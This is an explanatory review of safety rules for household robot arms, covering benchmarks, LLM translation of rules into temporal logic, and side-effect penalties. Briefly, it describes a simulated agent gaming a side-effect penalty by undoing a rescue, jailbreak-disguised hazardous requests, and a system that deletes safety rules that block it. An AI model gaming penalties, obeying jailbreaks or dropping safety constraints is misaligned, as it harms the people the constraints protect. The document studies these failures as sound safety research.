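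ManiGuard's results seem closer to LIBERO's. The two most successful fine-tuned policies had engaged violation rates of 21% and 25%, compared with 32% for GR00T N1.6 and 42% for SmolVLA. Success still doesn't determine safety. π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but their overall violation rates differed by six percentage points.

Task length may explain part of the disagreement between the two sets of tasks in SafeManip, since LIBERO has no tasks in the longest group. On RoboCasa365, the share of rollouts with a violation rose from 12% for the shortest tasks to 60% for the longest. Longer tasks contain more events, so some increase is expected, but violations per event also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

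### Putting the rule in the prompt

If a robot breaks a rule that nobody told it about, the obvious remedy is to state the rule. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of three policies with the rule left out of the instruction, stated in plain language, or written in LTLf. They tested each version with the kind of prompt it had seen in training. These are the shares of engaged rollouts without a violation:

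| Tasks and policy | No rule | Plain language | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

In the Jar tasks, plain language helped all three policies by 11 to 13 points. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 engaged rollouts, so any one gain could be chance, but a real effect is more likely because all three policies gained by similar amounts. Plain language may have worked better than LTLf because it explained that lifting an open jar would spill the contents. In the Stack tasks, no format was consistently best.

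In the Jar tasks, π0.5's safe-success rate fell from 26.9% without the rule to 24.4% with the rule in plain language and 14.1% with it in LTLf. In the Stack tasks, the rate rose from 20.2% without the rule to 22.6% with plain language and 27.4% with LTLf. So for this policy, the format that looks best depends on whether the tester wants fewer violations once the robot acts or more tasks completed safely.

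Safety rules that a policy hasn't seen in training can lower its success rate much more than its violation rate. Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompts of one version of GR00T N1.5 without retraining it. A short instruction to act cautiously lowered success from 43.9% to 26.4% and the violation rate from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long list of specific rules lowered success to 6.9% and the violation rate to 65.1%. These figures are comparable only with one another, because the training comparison gives 54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of rollouts for the same version.

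Language models that write plans respond better to safety rules. In *SENTINEL*, the share of safe plans from Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 82.2% without safety rules to 90.6% with rules in plain language and 91.2% with rules written as formulas. The other two models discussed above also improved, and formulas had a slight advantage for all three. A planner works with named actions and objects, so it can directly compare a plan with a rule such as "the stove must eventually be off", while a VLA has to turn the same words into joint movements.

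### Simulated and physical violations

Peng and colleagues tested the three strongest fine-tuned policies on a physical Franka arm, using one Clutter task and a shortened Cabinet task that ended once the drawer was open. Each policy attempted both tasks in the original set-up and with a recoloured target or moved objects. Each of the 12 combinations of policy, task and set-up had 30 simulated and 30 physical rollouts.

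Across these combinations, simulated and physical rates were strongly correlated for task success (r = 0.91) and safe success (r = 0.88). Simulated and physical tests also ranked the policies in the same order by safe success in all four matched settings. Violation rates were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). For example, GR00T N1.6 broke the rule in 40% of simulated and 70% of physical rollouts on the original Cabinet task. After the changes, it broke the rule in 30% of simulated and 13% of physical rollouts.

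The Clutter task accounts for some of the mismatch. The simulator's monitor found no violations in 180 matched Clutter rollouts, while the operator recorded 57 in 180 physical ones, 53 of them after a change of colour or position. The mismatch remains without Clutter, since the six Cabinet combinations alone have a correlation of about 0.02. Across both tasks, changing the scene lowered the simulated violation rate from 15% to 11% and raised the physical rate from 18% to 50%.

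The operator may also have judged more strictly than the monitor, for example by counting a cup slamming into a plate as unsafe even if neither tilts by 45°. With 12 combinations, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.6, so the experiment doesn't prove that simulated violations are uninformative. But testers can't yet use the violation rate in ManiGuard's simulator to estimate the rate in a real kitchen, even when the simulated success rate is a good guide.

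## Experiments in which language models write the specifications

Few households could pay a logician to write rules for their robot, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In an early example, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presents a "safety chip", a module for robots that plan with a language model.

### A translator, an expert and an automaton

A designer states each rule in English. GPT-4 picks out the words that refer to objects or places, and a program matches each of them to the most similar name in a fixed list. Placeholders then replace the names, as in "don't pick up A before putting B in C". GPT-4 translates the resulting sentence into LTL, and the program puts the names back. An expert in LTL checks the formula, which is easier than writing one. The program then joins all the formulas with "and" and compiles them into an automaton.

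The robot's planner, also GPT-4, proposes one action at a time. If an action would make it impossible to satisfy the rules, the module blocks it and adds an explanation to the planner's prompt. For example, if the robot has opened the fridge and tries to finish without closing it, the planner has to add a step to close it.

Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, with one to five rules per task. These are the averages for tasks with rules about handling objects:

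| System | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without rules | 94% | 30% |
| Planner with rules in English | 100% | 56% |
| Module, unchecked formulas | 88% | 94% |
| Module, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% |

The 100% result is unsurprising, because the same formulas block the actions and define the violations, and the simulator supplies the true state. The results with unchecked formulas are more informative. Mistranslated rules let some violations through and blocked actions that the tasks needed. In simpler tests of the order of visiting rooms, unchecked formulas lowered completion from 98% to 76%.

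The researchers also ran two tasks on a Spot robot with up to ten rules. With expert-checked formulas, the robot never broke a rule and completed 98% of its tasks. When the planner had the rules only in its prompt, it obeyed all of them in 34% of runs, and in no runs with more than five rules. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model would probably do better. Many of the rules had nothing to do with danger, such as one that required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book, so the test measured obedience more than safety.

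### Four kinds of translation error

A translation can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | "Keep the kettle upright" | G (upright(kettle) |
| Valid syntax, wrong meaning | "You can't go to the oven if you haven't picked up the gloves" | ¬held(gloves) W at(oven) |
| Right meaning, wrong object or signal | "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" | ¬held(pie) W in(fish, freezer) |
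| Faithful formula, inadequate instruction | "Never touch anyone with the knife" | G ¬touch(knife, person) |

The first formula lacks a closing bracket. The second forbids the robot from picking up the gloves until it is at the oven, which reverses the intended order. The third lets the robot pick up the pie once the fish is in the freezer. The last matches the user's instruction exactly, but it allows the blade to pass 1 cm from someone's face.

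Yang and colleagues' paper contains real examples of two of these errors. Their prompt gives GPT-4 sample translations, and the translation of "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" has the same reversal as the oven rule. In an illustration of the method, "fridge" becomes a freezer in the formula.

A formula can also use the wrong signal even when it concerns the right object. If the knife rule measures clearance from the gripper instead of the blade, the robot can keep the gripper 0.30 m from a person while the tip of a long knife touches them.

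Syntactically valid formulas often have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a translator whose formulas were syntactically correct in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the reference in only 27.8%. Two further automatic checks tested whether at least one run could satisfy the formula and at least one could violate it. Since 86.2% of the outputs passed all three checks, at least 58% of all outputs passed them and still had the wrong meaning.

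In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) scored existing systems separately on matching names to objects. They found that the systems accurately translated sentences with placeholders but struggled to connect the result to a particular environment.

### Voting and trees

Translating the same instruction many times can reduce errors of meaning. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to explain and rephrase each command in 20 ways. A second model, trained on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas, writes ten formulas for each version. A program sorts the 200 candidates into groups of logically equivalent formulas and picks one from the largest group. This voting raised accuracy from 87.4% to 95.2% for commands about moving blocks from racks into boxes, and from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone navigation.

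If errors among the 200 candidates were independent and 87% of the candidates were correct, the correct formula would almost always win the vote. The 4.8% error rate that remains on block commands therefore suggests that the model mistranslates some commands in much the same way every time. Voting can't correct those errors, and a large majority for the wrong formula may make a reviewer too confident.

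SELP also uses the chosen formula while its planner writes a plan. If the next action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, the program sets that action's probability to zero and the planner chooses again. In the block tasks, 93.6% of SELP's plans obeyed the commands, compared with 69.6% without this step and 73.2% for the 2023 safety module. SELP also planned faster, averaging 8 seconds compared with the older module's 52.

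NL2SpaTiaL translates instructions into formulas built from SpaTiaL's geometric relations. The language model writes a tree in which each operator contains the parts it applies to. A program checks the tree, for example that "until" has exactly two parts, and then converts it into a formula. Any tree that passes gives valid syntax, so the model doesn't have to match brackets.

Luo and colleagues compared trees with formulas written directly as text. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 98% on shallow formulas with either method. On the most deeply nested formulas, it matched the reference in 70.4% of cases with trees and 48.9% with text. GPT-5.2, given only five examples, scored 42% with trees and 18% with text. Even when valid syntax was guaranteed, the models often got the meaning of deeply nested formulas wrong.

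The test instructions were also unusually explicit. The researchers generated the formulas first, turned them into English with fixed templates, and had a language model rephrase the English with access to the formula. A typical instruction is to keep the red block above the blue block throughout time steps 5 to 20. People who tell a robot to be careful with the knife don't specify a relation, a tolerance or a time interval, so accuracy on such instructions could be much lower.

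### From a written formula to a moving arm

In *STeP*, GPT-5.4 writes one STL formula for the whole task from the instruction and the scene. The formula combines conditions that must always hold, such as avoiding an obstacle, with goals to reach in order. A program splits the goals into subtasks and attaches all the conditions to each one. The robot's controller chooses motions partly by their robustness, and a monitor calls GPT-5.4 again if a safety margin falls too low or the robot misses a goal's deadline.

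The researchers added 49 constraints to LIBERO tasks, such as keeping out of a region or waiting before a step. They compared the system with a version in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of an STL formula:

| | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL formula | 88% | 20% | 80% |
| Cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |

Much of the gain in the last column comes from completing more tasks. But the formula seems to have helped with safety too, since about 9% of completed tasks violated a constraint with STL, compared with about 26% with the cost function. The results don't show how many of the remaining violations came from wrong formulas and how many from the controller failing to follow correct ones.

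The scores also helped the robot recover from failure. In one test, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. The record of robustness showed that the drawer had stopped partly open, which helped the model infer that it had to remove the bottle. With this record and other details of the failed attempt, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with four without them.

GPT-5.4 can only combine predicates from a fixed library. This keeps every formula executable, but the model can't write a proper rule about a hazard that no predicate describes. SENTINEL's short list of object states imposes the same limit.

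### Rules that accumulate

The systems above translate what a user asks for. Others write rules that nobody requested. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one language model to plan and another as a critic, which reads completed runs and proposes rules of this form:

G (condition → X action allowed or forbidden)

If a robot tried to soak a rag before turning on the tap, the critic could forbid soaking while the tap is off. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so the robot could retry a task with rules learned from that same task. The gain may therefore be smaller on new tasks.

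Most of these rules prevent wasted or impossible actions, and the household test didn't measure harm. If the planner runs into the same rule too often, the program deletes it so that the robot can try other strategies, which would be dangerous for a safety rule. If a robot kept trying to carry a knife past a child, the program would eventually delete the rule against it. The critic also learns only from what has already happened, and a simulator may not report near misses even if it reports failures such as a dry tap.

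NEXUS, the planning system of Cui and colleagues, tries to anticipate harm. Before each action, a language model judges whether it is dangerous. If so, the system turns that judgement into an LTL rule by the two-stage vote described earlier and keeps the rule for later tasks. In one example, a user asks the robot to pour coffee from a bowl onto a laptop. The model describes the risk in three ways and writes five formulas for each. These are three of the candidates:

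- G ¬pour(bowl, laptop, coffee), which would still allow the robot to use a mug
- G ¬pouredLiquid(laptop, water), which names the wrong liquid
- G ¬pouredLiquid(laptop, liquid), which won the vote

The selected rule protects the laptop from coffee only if the planner's vocabulary defines coffee as a liquid. If two of the three descriptions had led to the narrow rule about the bowl, the system would have selected and kept that rule instead.

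On 50 hazardous tasks, Cui and colleagues compared ways of writing the rules. "Similarity" is how closely a formula's automaton resembled the nearest of several reference formulas:

| Method | Invalid syntax | Similarity | Hazardous tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula | 19.7% | 61.4% | 42.1% |
| SELP's vote, 15 formulas | 0% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| Two-stage vote, 3 × 5 formulas | 0% | 88.3% | 89.3% |

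In the main test, NEXUS first practised on 40 tasks, then attempted 299 safe and 299 hazardous ones. It completed 75% of the safe tasks and carried out 1.7% of the hazardous ones. The best of five other planners with added safety prompts carried out 4.4% of the hazardous tasks. When the researchers disguised the hazardous requests with jailbreak prompts, NEXUS carried out 0.7% and the others at least 12%. NEXUS probably did better because it checks the planned action instead of the user's wording.

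These hazards come from the request itself. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their planner's model is too coarse to represent slipping grasps or the flow of poured liquid. The planner can reject a request to pour coffee on a laptop, but it can't detect that an arm filling a nearby cup is about to splash the laptop.

### Formulas in place of instructions

A formula can also serve as an instruction to the robot's neural network. ManiGuard's prompts added an LTLf rule to an ordinary instruction, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, replace the instruction with a temporal-logic formula. Their VLA receives camera images, the state of the arm and a graph of the formula, in which every relation is tied to particular objects.

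Replacing English instructions with formulas at first made the robot perform worse. In CALVIN, a simulated test with chains of five subtasks, a policy built on a standard vision-language model completed an average of 3.49 subtasks with English instructions and 2.69 with formulas. After the researchers pretrained the model on robot data with formulas, the average rose to 3.80. Pretraining on the same robot data with English instructions gave 3.61, so the whole method had a modest advantage of 0.19 subtasks.

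Formulas helped more when order mattered. On a task that required swapping two bowls using an empty plate, the pretrained policy succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 5% for a policy given English instructions and no such pretraining. The formula included steps that the English left implicit, so some of this gain may come from the extra information rather than the logical notation.

All the tests took place in simulation. A program built the formulas from the benchmarks' task definitions, so the study doesn't show how well the policy would handle formulas written by a language model. If such a formula named the wrong drawer, the policy would have no English sentence that could reveal the mistake. Giving a network a formula as input doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it, so a separate monitor has to check whether it does.

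### Which tests detect which errors

| Test | Syntax | Meaning | Object or signal | Inadequate instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | yes | no | no | no |
| Equivalence to a reference, with placeholders | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equivalence to a reference, with real names | yes | yes | wrong names only | no |
| Runs scored with the generated formula | yes | no | no | no |
| Runs scored with separate rules or judged by people | yes | if it affects a run | if it affects a run | if the judge looks for the harm |

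NL2SpaTiaL's accuracy figures belong in the second row because its objects have labels such as "object 1". Comparing real names would reveal that a specification used a freezer in place of a fridge, but not that a variable called "knife clearance" actually measured the distance to the gripper. The main NEXUS test belongs in the last row because the simulator checks whether the robot reached a dangerous state that the benchmark had defined in advance. Liu and colleagues use one specification to define the task, instruct the policy and judge success, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

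Agreement with a reference formula isn't evidence of safety, because the reference may be inadequate. A model can translate the rule about the coffee machine and the book perfectly without making anyone safer. If the reference is only G ¬touch(knife, person), a formula that matches it exactly also lets the robot move the knife past a person at a distance of 1 cm.

Disagreement with the reference isn't evidence that a formula is dangerous either. If the reference requires a clearance of 0.30 m, a stricter formula that requires 0.40 m scores zero, as does one that omits clearance. Testing for safety requires collecting harmful and harmless runs, having people label them without seeing the formula, and checking that the formula separates the two groups.

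### Who should write the rules

The case for model-written rules is that they cover more situations and save time. A model can write a rule for each new object or request, while an expert would have to visit every kitchen. The two-stage vote takes about 18 seconds per formula, but the stored rules save time later. After 40 practice tasks, NEXUS handled a hazardous request in 31 seconds on average instead of 55.

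The argument for experts is based on accountability and review. If a robot injures someone, an investigator will want to know who approved the rule and why. An expert can explain the choice of 0.30 m, but a vote among 15 samples shows only which formula was most common. Small error rates also add up. If a translator gets 98% of rules right and its errors are independent, a set of 50 rules has only a 36% chance of having no errors.

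Experts make mistakes too, as the reversed example in the 2023 prompt shows, and specifications become harder to review as rules are combined. The automata for SELP's block tasks have on average 338 states and about 26,000 transitions, too many to check by reading. A reviewer could instead look at each rule separately, along with a few short runs that it allows and a few that it forbids. The reversal would be obvious from a run that satisfies the rule even though the robot reaches the oven without gloves.

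The evidence favours having models draft the rules and people approve them, as in the 2023 module. A robot could still apply a newly drafted prohibition while the rule awaits review, since an overly strict rule usually does no worse than make a task fail. But sometimes it does more harm, as when a robot forbidden to touch the stove can't turn off a burner that someone left on. A person should always have to approve deleting or loosening a safety rule.

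## What hand-written specification sets leave out

A monitor can check only the rules on its list, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Suppose the robot carries the knife to a drawer that is already open. The knife stays at least 0.34 m from the person, the blade points at least 72° away from them, and the contact force peaks at 18 N. All three margins are positive, so the run satisfies the knife rule. But on the way, the robot's elbow brushes a glass, which slides into the sink and cracks. The robot then moves on to its next task, leaving the drawer open 60 cm above the floor, where a toddler can reach the knife.

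The monitor worked correctly. The formula contains no signal for the glass or the drawer, and it covers only 8 seconds. Running the clearance clause for another hour wouldn't help much, because it would report a violation only once the child's hand was near the blade.

Larger rule sets would miss much of this run too. SafeManip allows contact that lasts less than a second, and none of the 20 rules that Huang and colleagues enforce requires the robot to close a drawer. In ManiGuard, the rule for Cabinet tasks protects the target and one named obstacle. If the glass is that obstacle, the monitor reports a violation when it tips past 45°. But the monitor reports nothing if the glass lands upright in the sink, even if it is cracked, because the "dropped" predicate applies only near the floor. Closing the drawer is part of the task's goal, so a robot that leaves it open fails the task without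 violating the safety rule.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that "safe" in ManiGuard means the run violated none of the encoded rules, and that the verdict is only as complete as the predicates and the simulated physics. Kim and colleagues' survey of long-horizon manipulation uses a broader definition, under which the knife run was unsafe twice. It counts as unsafe any failure that can harm people, damage objects or leave a task in a state from which the robot can't recover.

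### Why adding rules is not enough

A designer could add one rule about the glass and another about the drawer, but on the next run the robot's elbow might hit a plant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room. A penalty for breaking the vase would not protect anything else in the room. If an objective covers only one part of the environment, a robot that optimises it will treat everything else as unimportant, and may do great damage there for a tiny gain in the task.

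The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. To predict the result of an action by logic, a program needs statements of what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts, someone might have to write n × m statements about what stays unchanged. A kitchen with 40 objects and five properties each has 200 facts, so 30 robot skills would need up to 6,000 such statements. Harm can also depend on combinations of facts, such as a knife being in a drawer that is open.

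Planning programs usually assume that an action changes only what its description mentions, which avoids a long list of everything the action leaves unchanged. In such a program, "put the knife in the drawer" moves only the knife. The assumption fails if the robot's elbow knocks something over along the way. For safety, a designer can instead require the robot to change only what the description mentions.

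### "Change nothing the task does not require"

STL can't refer back to an earlier value, so a program first computes c(o), the amount by which object o has changed since the start. With ε(o) for a tolerance, the catch-all rule is:

G ∀o (¬needed(o) → c(o) ≤ ε(o))

Here "needed" is true of objects that the task requires the robot to change, in this case only the knife. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the monitor reports the glass as soon as it has slid 2 cm, before it falls, and nobody had to think of glasses in advance. But the rule also forbids many harmless or useful things:

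- The robot lifts a towel off the drawer and puts it back.
- The person picks up a mug.
- The robot opens a drawer, which moves all the cutlery inside.
- The robot switches off a burner that someone forgot.
- The robot closes the drawer after putting the knife away.

The last item shows a deeper problem. The drawer was open at the start and the instruction asked only for the knife to go in, so the catch-all rule permits leaving the drawer open and forbids closing it. The danger comes from combining a change the task required (the knife in the drawer) with something that stayed the same (the open drawer), so it isn't a side effect.

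Checking only the last step of the run would allow the robot to move the towel and put it back, but it would also allow the robot to swing a pan of boiling water over someone's head and return it to the stove. The designer could instead list exceptions for towels, cutlery and burners. This list could also be incomplete, but its gaps are easier to notice than gaps in a list of prohibitions, because a missing exception causes a false alarm and a missing prohibition causes none.

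### Which baseline to compare with

The mug causes a false alarm because the rule compares the kitchen with its starting state. It would be better to compare it with how the kitchen would have been if the robot had done nothing. The person would have taken the mug anyway, so the robot isn't responsible for its absence.

A tester can record this baseline in a simulator, though not in a real kitchen, by reloading the scene and keeping the robot still. The program then computes c(o) as the difference between the two recordings at each step. This takes a second simulation, and the result can mislead if a simulated person reacts to the robot. For example, if the person steps aside for the arm and puts a mug down somewhere else, the mug's new position will look like a side effect.

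The inaction baseline causes a different problem if a designer uses the rule to train the robot. Suppose a jar is rolling off the table and the user asks the robot to catch it. The jar would have broken without the robot, so an intact jar counts as a change and is penalized. The robot can remove the penalty by dropping the jar after collecting its reward for the catch. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this behaviour in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, with a simulated agent that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt.

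Their remedy is to compare each step with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing for that step alone. Once the robot has caught the jar, the baseline contains an intact jar, so dropping it counts as a change. However, if the robot opens a drawer, the baseline for every later step contains an open drawer. The robot is penalized for opening the drawer but then has no incentive to close it.

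### Relative reachability

The catch-all rule treats a glass that has moved 10 cm like one that has broken. Impact measures try to distinguish important changes from trivial ones without a list of valuable objects. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts the situations that the robot could have brought about from the baseline but can no longer bring about, or can reach only more slowly:

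penalty = (1/N) × the sum over all N states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

If the outcomes of actions are certain, R(x, s) is γ^k, where k is the fewest steps the robot needs to get from x to s and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the robot can't reach s from x, R(x, s) is 0.

Take a kitchen where only two things can vary: the glass is intact or broken, and the drawer is open or shut. The robot can open the drawer, close it or break the glass in one step each, but can't mend the glass. If γ is 0.9 and the baseline is an intact glass and an open drawer, the penalties are:

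| Glass | Drawer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | open | 0 |
| Intact | shut | 0.0475 |
| Broken | open | 0.475 |
| Broken | shut | 0.475 |

Once the glass is broken, the robot can't reach either state with an intact glass. Those states had reachabilities of 1 and 0.9 from the baseline, so the penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475. The penalty for closing the drawer is only a tenth as large because the robot can open it again. The measure therefore penalizes breaking the glass much more heavily, although nobody specified that glasses matter. But it gives the open drawer a penalty of zero.

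No program can go through all the states of a real kitchen, since even 200 yes-or-no facts give about 10^60 of them. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method, attainable utility preservation, that instead checks how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The simulated agents behaved cautiously even when the researchers generated those goals at random. However, the experiments used small grid worlds, which are far simpler than a kitchen where a robot arm handles crockery.

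A second objection is that whether a change can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Cracking an egg for an omelette is irreversible but harmless, and a burn hurts even though it heals. A designer can exempt the egg and give some states more weight than others, but this brings back the value judgements that the measure was supposed to avoid. Reachability also concerns what the robot could do later. The robot's ability to close the drawer doesn't protect a toddler who reaches it first.

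Some of these problems matter less for testing. A robot can't exploit a penalty it never trained on, so the trick with the jar isn't a concern. A tester can also use the measure to sort recordings for review, with the largest unexplained changes first, and leave the verdict to a person.

### Scoring damage instead of listed rules

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, take a more physical approach. Their software gives the robot and every object in a simulated home a health score, which starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. At each step, mechanical damage to a part is:

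damage = Λ × max(α F∥ + β F⊥ − threshold, 0)

F∥ is the total contact force along the direction of the part's acceleration and is large in impacts. F⊥ is the remaining contact force and is large when something squeezes the part or presses it against a fixed surface. The user sets α, β, Λ and the threshold for each part. Heat damage depends in the same way on how far the temperature is outside a tolerated range, and liquid damage on how many simulated drops touch the object.

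Suppose the glass has α = β = 1, Λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 30 N. A 6 N brush from the elbow does no damage. If the glass then hits the sink with a force of 150 N for one step, it loses 0.5 × (150 − 30) = 60 points. No rule has to mention sinks, elbows or how long the contact lasted.

In OopsieVerse's experiments on training safer policies, a run counted as safe if every health score stayed above 95, which can be written as G ∀o (health(o) > 95). This is still a rule, but a catch-all one that ignores harmless changes, such as a towel moving without losing health.

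The researchers also tested Nvidia's GR00T without further training. These are six of the eight tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

Over all eight tasks, GR00T completed 60% of runs on average, but only 11% without damage, so about four in five completed runs caused damage. (The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every per-task percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25.) By comparison, 6 to 21% of successful runs broke ManiGuard's rules. The difference doesn't show how much damage the rules miss, because the tasks, policies and thresholds all differ. Scoring the same recordings with both methods would measure that directly.

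Hand-set thresholds could also exaggerate the damage. If almost every successful attempt to open a microwave is counted as damaging something, either the robot is very rough or the threshold is too strict. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate fracture, burning and the effects of liquids.

A test on a physical arm suggests that the scores reflect some harms people recognise, at least in two tasks designed around those harms. The researchers trained one set of policies on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, and another on demonstrations that excluded every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Over 20 trials each, the first set behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%, for example by toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop. Task completion was similar, at 70% and 75%.

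Damage scores also have gaps. OopsieVerse gives people no health score. An open drawer or a knife that passes 1 cm from someone's face causes no damage, so neither affects the scores. The clearance rule would detect the near miss with the knife, so a tester needs both the rule and the damage scores.

### Comparing the rules with hazard inventories

Another way to look for gaps is to compare a rule set with an independently compiled list of hazards. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of robots doing dangerous things at home. The hazards come from a language model's survey and from injury reports by about 100 US hospitals. They fall into four categories: cutting and piercing; blunt impact and crushing; heat, chemicals and electricity; and damage to the surroundings.

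*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that plan a robot's actions. Its rules cover fire, water, injury, object damage and pollution. Some set a deadline, such as turning off a tap within three steps, and others set a precondition, such as cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it.

The table compares the hazards in both inventories with the rules in the two manipulation benchmarks:

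| Hazard | SafeManip | ManiGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and piercing | no specific rule | no rule |
| Blunt impact and crushing | contact longer than a second, with no force limit | named objects must not fall or topple |
| Heat, chemicals, electricity | contents must suit the appliance | no rule |
| Appliance left on | no rule | no rule |
| Water | poured liquid must end up in a suitable place; no rule to turn off the tap | no spills, in 26 tasks |
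| Dangerous item left within reach | no rule | no rule |
| Damage during transport | steady grip, deliberate release, settling | no falls or toppling; jars and lids closed first |
| Pollution | nothing clean after raw food | the robot never touches the food |

Neither rule set mentions people, so the first two rows are the most serious gaps. Both sets also mostly govern how a robot handles things during a task, and rarely the state it leaves things in afterward. In ManiGuard, a rollout ends once the goal has held for ten steps, so the recording stops before an appliance left on or a drawer left open could hurt anyone.

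Planning benchmarks handle this better. Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025), in *VESTABENCH*, attach safety goals to the final state of 150 household tasks. After making toast, the robot must have turned off the toaster. After cleaning a stove, it must have turned off the sink's tap and closed the cabinet. A similar goal would detect the open drawer in the knife example. With a deadline, it becomes a rule that a monitor can check during the run:

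G (inside(knife, drawer) → F[0 s, 10 s] shut(drawer))

The inventories are incomplete too. The six areas of the home in HomeSafe-Bench don't include a kitchen, although some videos show a microwave. SPOC's list lacks SafeManip's rule against reaching into a half-open drawer. People also disagree about what they see. In HomeSafe-Bench, 238 videos needed new labels because two annotators disagreed about the type, severity or timing of the danger, or how hard it was to recognise.

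SPOC tested whether language models follow sensible safety rules that nobody stated, using ten models from 2024 and 2025 and 25 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28% of the tasks without a violation when the prompt stated the rules, and 1.3% when it didn't. The other nine models scored between 0 and 24% with the rules and 0% without them. Newer models probably do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a model's common sense when a rule is missing from the specification set.

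### Ways to find missing rules

**Hazard analysis** works through a robot's actions before anyone gets hurt. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts ask how each command could be dangerous in four ways. For "close the drawer", the answers might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't give it | a child reaches the knife |
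| The robot gives it when it shouldn't | the drawer traps a hand |
| It comes too early or too late | the drawer hits the knife as it goes in |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | the drawer stays ajar, or the motor keeps pushing against an obstacle |

Analyzing the robot's commands can reveal harms that have never happened, including those caused by a failure to act, which the catch-all rule misses. But the analysis depends on the list of commands and on the analysts' imagination. No command tells the robot to hit a glass with its elbow, so the analysts might never consider it.

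Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have both missed by working independently and comparing their lists. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hazards. It probably found about half of all the hazards too, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely if they have similar training.

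**Deliberately altered behaviour** tests the rules directly. A tester takes a recording that passes, changes one thing and runs the monitor again. In the altered recording, the robot might leave the drawer open, nudge a glass off the worktop or put the knife down with the blade over the edge. Suppose a tester makes 40 such changes, reviewers judge 30 of them harmful, and the rules detect 21 of those. The other nine point to a missing rule or a faulty predicate. A program can generate many alterations by moving each object in turn, but the test covers only the kinds of change that somebody programmed. Even if the rules detected all 30, they could still miss a different kind of harm, such as a hot pan on a plastic mat.

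**Reviewing incidents** can reveal harms that nobody imagined and give some idea of how common they are. But hospital reports mostly describe injuries caused by people, and they leave out near misses and broken glasses. Robots may fail in ways that people don't, such as holding a blade at a toddler's eye level while waiting for the next instruction. Records from robots would be more relevant, but rare harms take a long time to appear in them. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 knife carries, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in the first 10,000.

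A vision-language model could search recordings for harms that no rule covers, though people would still have to check what it reports. In HomeSafe-Bench, the model with the highest overall score, InternVL3.5-8B, reported danger in 97% of the videos. But it warned too early in 54% of them, before the robot had begun to move towards the danger, and at the best time in only 22%. Every video contains a hazard, so the results don't measure how often the model would flag a harmless run.

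**Adding a rule after each failure** closes a gap that is known to exist. Testers can also apply the new rule to old recordings to see how many runs they had wrongly called safe, if the recordings contain the necessary signals. However, something has to go wrong first. The new rule may also be too narrow, like the penalty for the vase, unless it covers a whole class such as fragile objects. It can also conflict with existing rules. A robot that must close the drawer within ten seconds may trap the fingers of someone reaching for a spoon, unless the rule makes an exception for hands.

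If a year passes in which no failure leads to a new rule, the specification set probably covers most of what goes wrong in the homes and tasks seen that year. A new skill, a new appliance or a baby who has learned to crawl can make the set incomplete again, even if no formula changes.
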